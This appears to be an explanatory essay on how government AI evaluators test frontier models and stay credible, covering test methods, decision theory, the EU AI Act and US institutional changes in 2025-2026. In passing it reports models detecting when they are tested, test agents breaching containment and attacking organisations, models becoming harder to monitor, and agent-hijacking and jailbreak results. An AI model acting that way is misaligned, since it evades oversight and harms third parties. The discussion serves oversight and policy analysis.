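# How government AI evaluators can stay credible when asked for go/no-go verdicts

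## Government AI evaluators and the step from test result to verdict

A government AI evaluator is a public body, inside government or answerable to it, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It mostly tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Britain's evaluator, the AI Security Institute (AISI), grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In the European Union, the AI Office does this work as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and several other countries have similar institutes.

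The statements a government AI evaluator makes can differ a good deal in strength. A *finding* states what a test showed under stated conditions, for example that a model with its safeguards off broke into a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts. A *threshold determination* states whether the model meets a criterion set in advance. A *verdict* concludes that something, such as the model's release, may or may not go ahead. Tests produce findings. Reaching a verdict also requires premises that the test does not supply, about what harm the ability would lead to and how much of that harm is tolerable.

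### How a pre-release test runs

Nobody outside an AI company can test its unreleased models unless the company gives them access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper on evaluators outside government, distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access opens up the weights (the numbers set by training, which in effect are the model), the training data and the development documents.

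Government evaluators want more access to a model than customers get. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its methods published before the institute changed its name, asks for both the version the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also asks for the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on chosen examples. American practice looks similar. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and CAISI had by then completed more than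 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards off to learn what it can do, which matters because a determined attacker may get around the safeguards or steal the weights. They can also test it with the safeguards on to learn how hard it is to access those abilities. A model can do badly on one test and well on the other, so a headline that a model "can help build a weapon" means little unless readers know whether the safeguards were on.

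Evaluators derive the tasks from a risk model, which describes the steps by which an ability could lead to real harm. At the time of *Early lessons*, AISI's work covered chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, autonomous action, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps to cause a mass poisoning, so evaluators use proxies and then have to show that the proxies are good. The least laborious kind of test is a set of questions that another language model marks against a rubric written by experts. In agent tests, the model gets tools and works through a task in many steps. A common format is "capture the flag", where the model must find a hidden string in a target computer system. In red teaming, human specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. The most laborious kind is the uplift study, which compares the performance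 of people who have the model with that of people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

Few of the laborious tests fit into the time before a launch, so the AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme with tiers. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work. A real jump in ability calls for several weeks of expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. A light test that misses a danger never triggers the heavier test that would have caught it, and the institute named this weakness as an open scientific question. To save time, staff write and review the experimental plan before the model arrives, including the form of the headline claims they expect to make. This also leaves less room to adjust the analysis once the results are in.

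To interpret a raw score, evaluators need to compare the model with earlier models or with people, who may be experts or novices depending on which group the risk model covers. The comparison also depends on whether those people had internet access, how much time they had, and whether anyone paid them to try hard. "Matches human experts" therefore means that the model matched particular experts under particular conditions.

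After testing, evaluators send the results to the government and to the developer, ideally early enough for the developer to fix weaknesses before release. AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of these systems. In the United States, evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The public sees less because test reports can contain trade secrets and instructions for doing harm. AISI even gave each company and each testing exercise a code name.

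Most people who receive such a report would rather have a yes or a no. A company with a launch date wants clearance. A minister who will have to answer for a dangerous model would like to point to the experts who passed it. According to an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), governments do not want to rely on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both support some kind of US-led standards body. Campaigners also want a verdict, though a different one from the one companies hope for. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to take every enforcement step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

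### What a clean test leaves open

Success on a test is stronger evidence than failure. If a model carries out a dangerous task once, it can do it, and others can inspect the record and repeat the run. This conclusion can still be wrong, because a faulty grader may have passed a wrong answer or the testers may have tuned their prompts on the tasks they then scored. AISI keeps tuning and scoring tasks separate to prevent the second error. If the model fails, inability is only one of many possible reasons.

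A model can fail at a dangerous task 60 times in a row by chance even if its true success rate is nearly 5%. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of 60 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^60, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 4.9%. At any higher rate, more than 95% of tests of this size would produce at least one success. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper 95% bound on the true rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a success. Here that is 3/60, or 5%.

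A 5% success rate is still dangerous when the user can try again. At that rate, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts make success almost certain. To lower the upper bound to 1%, evaluators need 300 runs without a success, and to lower it to 0.1% they need 3,000. That is feasible for short questions with automatic marking but not for red teaming, where the AI Security Institute notes that testers usually try each scenario only once. The approximation behind these figures breaks down for very small samples, but the exact calculation for a single failed attempt gives an upper bound of 95%, so one failure rules out almost nothing.

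Even the 5% bound is optimistic, because it treats the 60 runs as independent draws from the situations that matter. If the runs were ten tasks with six attempts at each, and the model either reliably solved or reliably failed each task, the repeats would add no information. There would effectively be ten observations, and the exact bound would rise to about 26%.

Testers may also fail to find the best way to use a model, and running the same test more times does not fix this. A better prompt, fine-tuning or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and try repeatedly) may bring out abilities that the test missed. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and AISI acknowledged in *Early lessons* that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match what a well-motivated actor could achieve. What a model can do may also change after the test. People outside the company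 may publish a new agent framework a month after release, and the same weights can then do more than they did in the laboratory. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test a weaker guide to behaviour elsewhere.

An honest report of a negative finding would therefore be roughly that the testers did not see the ability with these tools, these prompts and this much effort. How much more they can conclude depends on how hard they tried and how far the model fell short. A model that gets nowhere near the first step of a ten-step task is more reassuring than one that stalls at the ninth, so AISI's advice to award partial credit is sensible. But neither hard testing nor a wide margin of failure demonstrates safety, and AISI itself has said that the science is too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe.

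### Where values enter

Suppose the evaluators resolve these problems and, after weighing the tests and the risk model, estimate a 10% probability that a model is dangerous. Should the company be allowed to release it?

There are two ways to go wrong. A *false clearance* lets through something that turns out to be dangerous. A *false alarm* stops or delays something that was acceptable. Let the cost of a false alarm be 1 and the cost of a false clearance be *R*, so that *R* states how many times worse the second mistake is. If the probability of danger is *p*, releasing the model carries an expected cost of *p* × *R*, and holding it back an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Holding back is the better choice when *pR* is greater than 1 − *p*, which comes to the same thing as

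*p* > 1/(1 + *R*).

An official who thinks a false clearance is four times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 1/5, or 20%, so she releases the model at a probability of 10%. A colleague who thinks a false clearance is nineteen times as bad has a threshold of 1/20, or 5%, so he holds it back. Both have read the same report and believe the 10% figure. At that probability, the decision changes at *R* = 9, so they disagree only about whether the true ratio is above or below 9.

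The test data can't help set this ratio, which depends on how one weighs a delayed medical tool against a possible cyberattack, and on whose losses count. The developer suffers much of the loss from a false alarm, while strangers may suffer most of the loss from a false clearance, so the two groups would probably arrive at different ratios even if everyone is honest.

The ratio *R* also affects how much testing is enough. If the evaluators' best estimate is a range from 3% to 15%, the official with the 20% threshold can release the model at once, because the whole range is below her threshold. Her colleague's 5% threshold falls inside the range, so he has good reason to ask for another month of tests. The formula is simplified, since it assumes that right decisions carry no losses and that there are only two options. A company can also release a model to a few customers first or add safeguards,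 and either would change the losses. Including these factors makes the calculation longer, but the result still depends on *R*.

Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner gave the classic statement of it in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we would need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

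Richard Jeffrey gave the obvious reply in 1956, that scientists need not accept any hypothesis. They can report the probability and let others decide how to act. This position is attractive for an AI evaluator, which could give the minister the 10% and let the minister pick the ratio. But Rudner had anticipated the reply. Settling on 10% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and an evaluator can do that too hastily or too slowly as well.

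Heather Douglas's 2000 paper, *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before any conclusion. In research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Classifying the doubtful slides as tumours produces more false alarms, while classifying them as healthy produces more false clearances, so the probability that later reaches the regulator depends on that choice. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide whether a run counts as a success if the model needed one small hint, or whether to spend a third week on elicitation when the second produced nothing. Each choice tilts the result a little towards one error or the other. I think Jeffrey's division of labour survives only in a weaker form, in which an evaluator can keep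 the large value judgement out of its report and state the small ones so that readers can dispute them.

In 1983, a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book. At the time, federal agencies were ruling on chemicals that might cause cancer, and critics suspected them of bending the science to fit the rules they wanted. The committee separated risk assessment from risk management. *Risk assessment* estimates how likely and how serious a harm is. For a chemical, this meant asking whether it causes the harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the chemical people encounter, and what overall risk follows. *Risk management* decides what to do about the risk, including how much of it to accept, and properly takes economics, engineering and politics into account.

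The Red Book advised against splitting assessors and managers into different organisations, though people often remember it as demanding that split. It asked agencies instead to keep the distinction between assessment and management clear in their thinking and their documents. It also recognised that assessors must repeatedly choose between assumptions that the data cannot decide, and recommended that agencies write guidelines for those choices in advance. People dispute whether the distinction holds up under pressure, but the terms are indispensable because they place the 10% in assessment and the *R* in management, which shows where the verdict is made.

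An evaluator that reports only test results and leaves the verdict to others may be ignored. David Cash, William Clark and colleagues addressed this problem in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), a study of how scientific advice on environment and development succeeds or fails in influencing action. They proposed that the people who use the advice must see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice is relevant to the decision at hand, credible advice rests on technically adequate evidence and argument, and legitimate advice comes from a process seen as fair, unbiased and respectful of people with differing values and interests. Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to improve one of these qualities often weaken another.

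When an evaluator is asked for a go/no-go verdict, a bare "safe to release" is as salient as advice can be, but it loses credibility if the tests could not support it, and legitimacy if people who would have chosen another *R* discover that the evaluator chose one for them. A 90-page list of findings avoids these problems but is far less salient. One solution is a *decision rule*, a criterion published before the evidence is in that states which results lead to which decision. People can then argue about *R* openly and in advance, and the evaluator only has to report whether the result met the criterion. *Early lessons* describes this as a long-term ambition, with thresholds tied to particular test results and to the actions they should trigger.

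### Who holds the power to decide

The evaluators in Britain and the United States have an advisory role. CAISI works through agreements with developers, and NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. AISI cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, according to CEPA. If either body thinks a model is too dangerous to release, it can tell the company and ministers, but others decide whether to release it.

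The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on providers whose models may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its powers as escalating steps in which the Office demands documents, then examines the model itself, then requires changes, with fines available at every step.

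The middle step makes the Office an evaluator. *Article 92* of the Act allows the Office to test a model when documents do not show whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July. Under them, access may extend to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may equal or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, the kind of guarantee British evaluators have to negotiate for.

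Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and it may have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A lawyer quoted by The Next Web notes that blocking an evaluation is itself an offence.

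The Commission's strongest instrument is an interim order, which can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. The Commission may issue one if the matter is urgent, there is a threat of serious damage, and there is a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. In the terms used above, the legislator has assumed a high *R* for emergencies and let the Commission act on weaker evidence. It has not given a figure, so the officials who apply the phrase "serious and substantiated" will have to decide how probable and how severe a danger must be. They work in the same institution that ran the tests, which makes the Commission both assessor and manager.

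The Act has no step at which the AI Office approves a general-purpose model for release. The Commission can block or delay a model, but not objecting to a model does not amount to clearing it. This suits the evidence, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can rarely show that it lacks one. The public may still take the lack of an objection as approval.

So far, government evaluators' access to models has not matched their legal power. When Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model in 2026 as too dangerous for general release, AISI, which has no power to compel companies, received access and published an evaluation within a week, according to CEPA. The Next Web reported that the EU asked for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model. During those months, according to IAPP, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure access, if needed,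 once its powers began in August. Voluntary access was faster in this case, but a company can withdraw it, and an evaluator that depends on it has a reason to hesitate before publishing something the company will dislike.

Staffing is another constraint. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office's new powers came with 38 additional staff. Christoph thought the Office was badly under-resourced for its mandate and that outside experts who can test a frontier model were even scarcer. Some of the method is also unfinished. In late November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a January workshop on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work within a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The open questions included who should qualify, what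 they should see, and on what grounds a company might redact or delay their report.

The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally alert the Office to risks from AI models. The European Commission says it appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026, most of them academics, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for the heavier duties. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. A simple majority of members can adopt one, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, and a third of members can ask the Office to request information from a provider, though the Office may refuse.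 An alert allows the Commission to use its powers of investigation but does not oblige it to act. The panel can therefore report a reasoned suspicion without having to judge whether a model should be released.

The first real trial of these arrangements began within days of the powers taking effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic then reported that Claude models had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October, and the Commission sent the companies formal requests for information that month. The panel contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's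 *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say in which instances models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open before the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision might slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

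The case may depend on a legal question before any scientific one. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covers such incidents when *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the requests in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Act could still apply if the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that reading fails, the Commission will have wide powers over models on the market but little over what happens in the laboratory before release, when a government evaluator's findings could still change what the company does.

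## The US testing centre in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the Biden-era US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and gave it a new mandate. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

Under the new mandate, CAISI could still do much of what a safety institute does. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also directed it to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The same small office would both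 test an industry's products and advocate for that industry.

At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Lutnick had described what he wanted from such a centre. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said people wanted a place to go and ask "Is this a safe model?", and added that the government was not going to regulate. Answering that question would mean giving a verdict, although the centre could only advise.

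### The DeepSeek evaluation

Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap R1 model had startled the industry that January. CAISI compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

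The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest on software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those built on American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

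CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, but the American rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives DeepSeek's rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

Lutnick said the evaluation made "clear that American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested only one foreign developer, so its results could not support a claim about foreign AI in general. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2, either. Whether a model is dangerous also depends on how it is used. The hijacking result gives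 a company good reason to worry if it lets a DeepSeek agent read its email, but little reason if it uses the model offline to solve mathematics problems.

Some of the exaggeration came from NIST itself. Its summary said that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American models, but NIST based this on a single American model that cost 35% less for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini.

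CAISI's own text was much more careful. It called the measurements methodologically limited and wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model". Both passages appear in a MeriTalk article, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, whose headline presents the minister's claim as the evaluators' finding. Members of Congress cited the evaluation when arguing for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. CAISI's findings were probably sound, but many people heard about them only as a verdict that CAISI had declined to give.

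### A lost director and vanished agreements

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he was out after four days. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department says it picked someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. An evaluator has a fair reason to keep a developer's recent employee away from tests of that developer's models, but it could do so by recusing him from those tests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to a different motive, the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic.

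Under Fall, CAISI announced its 5 May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under revised terms, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. All the agreements now reflected the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan and allowed tests in classified settings, NIST noted.

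Later in May the department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that detailed the three new agreements. Transformer's sources say that CAISI kept testing frontier models, so the removal may not have affected its work. But it made it harder for outsiders to find out the terms of the testing.

### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the main role in pre-release testing to other agencies and did not mention CAISI. Disputes inside the administration over how strict the testing scheme should be had delayed the order for weeks. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals-intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security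 Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to consult several other offices, including NIST.

The agencies first develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, then set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that description. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". This first, limited release may come well before any public launch. The government and the developer together choose the partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

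Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The scheme calls for a threshold determination, and a model that crosses the threshold gets more testing. Neither the order nor the EU's AI Act calls for anyone to certify a model as safe. But the order covers only cyber abilities. Much of the value of a decision rule is that outsiders can argue about where the threshold should lie, and they can't do so here because the benchmark is classified.

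After describing the benchmark and the threshold, the order provides that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with others. Read narrowly, the phrase refers only to setting the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* takes it to cover the decision on each model as well. So does the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which objects that the same official would set the standard and judge who meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. On either reading, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes, the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

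A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the report, and The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. The Standing also says CAISI published more than 40 evaluations before the halt, but NIST's figure of 40 was for completed evaluations, only a fraction of which had been made public.

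The halt was narrower in practice than the headlines suggested. On 17 July NIST released a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later came a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and an evaluation of GLM-5.3 followed. NIST's December 2026 list of the centre's output also includes guidance on handling incidents during AI training and a draft on measuring uplift, but no evaluation devoted to an American model since the halt or in the year before it. The order therefore seems to have stopped a kind of publication that CAISI had hardly begun.

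Some results for American models still reach the public because CAISI uses those models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with its system-level safeguards off, earned 57% of the available points on a test of writing software exploits, and that GPT-5.5 earned 41%. It does not report how well Mythos Preview's safeguards hold up.

### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

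At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its new Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models for every foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick signed the letter, and officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control arm, helped draft it. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Paganini, 2026, *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models*).

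The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so its reasons are known only at second hand. Reuters saw the letter. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, and that people could use them for cyberattacks. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official emphasised the company's conduct, complaining that it had responded recklessly to vulnerabilities in Fable 5 and had lost the government's trust. A test can support the claim that a safeguard fails, but it provides little evidence about whether a company is trustworthy. Anthropic objected that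 the decision was opaque and did not rest on clear technical evidence.

Commerce formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a contest to influence the president among former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence. Fall received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer judges that those tests had little effect on the outcome.

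That judgement is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. On the following Monday, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and his staff may have helped decide what the company had to fix. The pressure to restore access came from Bessent and Wiles. Wiles, who does not usually deal with AI policy, had already listened to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Mythos 5 was back for limited use by the end of June, after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". No one has published test results showing this progress, if there were any.

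The second decision came later in June, when two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. He had spoken that week to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

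"Approved" is a strange word for a scheme whose founding document, at most three weeks old at the time, disclaimed any power of preclearance. The request came before the agencies had finished the framework, so there was no agreed threshold for GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" ability. Such ability can be tested, but no agency has said which test showed it.

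CAISI's part in this is even harder to see. Transformer calls it peripheral here too, and notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The same is true of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos and Fable. Because some of CAISI's testing is classified, it may have found vulnerabilities that the companies could not publish, and outsiders can't credit it for those.

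People who agree on little else criticised the two interventions. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Sacks warned against abandoning the strategy of racing China, and the investor Mark Pincus, who wanted clear regulation, said it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". Companies could have prepared for a published threshold, even a strict one.

### An unpublished framework and a White House reporting line

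The agencies finished their framework around the deadline. On 4 August officials briefed a handful of companies on it and told them that the government would not release the text. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry worry that companies that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms they had not read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime". CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still secret.

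Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and then sued. The government responded quickly with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that secret criteria invite corruption and avoidable mistakes, and said the suit would continue.

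CAISI had lost its leader again by then. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the department had not done so by November.

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains that in the autumn Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI was therefore renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost identical to the June 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still provides for unclassified evaluations and voluntary agreements with developers.

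The Associated Press reported a bigger change on 8 November. CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

### Secrecy and closeness

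Publishing test results can help attackers. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits as an agent. Anyone who wants to misuse the model now knows which approach to try. The harm is small because GLM-5.2's weights are public, so users can strip out its safeguards anyway. Publishing a similar finding about an American model available only through its developer would help attackers far more, at least until the developer fixed the weakness. Companies also find it harder to train towards a secret benchmark. One startup founder warned Axios that developers might try to game whatever benchmarks the government adopts.

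These are good reasons to withhold prompts, transcripts and unpatched weaknesses, but weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a test took place, its conditions or its broad result. They hardly apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. Republican Senator Ted Budd made roughly this argument in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, praising the NSA's expertise and accepting the security concerns, but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" because outside researchers and companies build on its work.

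The argument for closeness to the president is that it could bring CAISI more money and attention. CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A loan from a government technology fund brought the 2026 total to about $15 million, by Transformer's count. In June, people with access to the president decided what would happen to three frontier models, and the head of CAISI was not prominent among them. An evaluator with that access might be heard. Britain offers some support for this, since the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and Transformer judges the institute to have more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington.

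Critics of the new reporting line fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press cites no case of this, but the reporting line's informality is still a fair reason for concern, because a formal line of authority would at least leave a record of who had asked for what. The Environmental Protection Agency made a more drastic version of the same move when it brought its research staff's work into its Administrator's office.

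If closeness to the president's advisers gets results to them faster, the evaluator becomes more salient, in the sense used by Cash and colleagues, and may lose nothing. But an informal arrangement also allows the advisers to give instructions about results, and the evaluator loses credibility if they do.

### Proposals for reform

CAISI has no statute of its own, so an administration can rename, redirect or abolish it at will. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in late June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI developers. Developers would need a licensed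 auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft's sponsors had not introduced it by July, and it had lost most Democratic support because of a clause overriding state AI laws.

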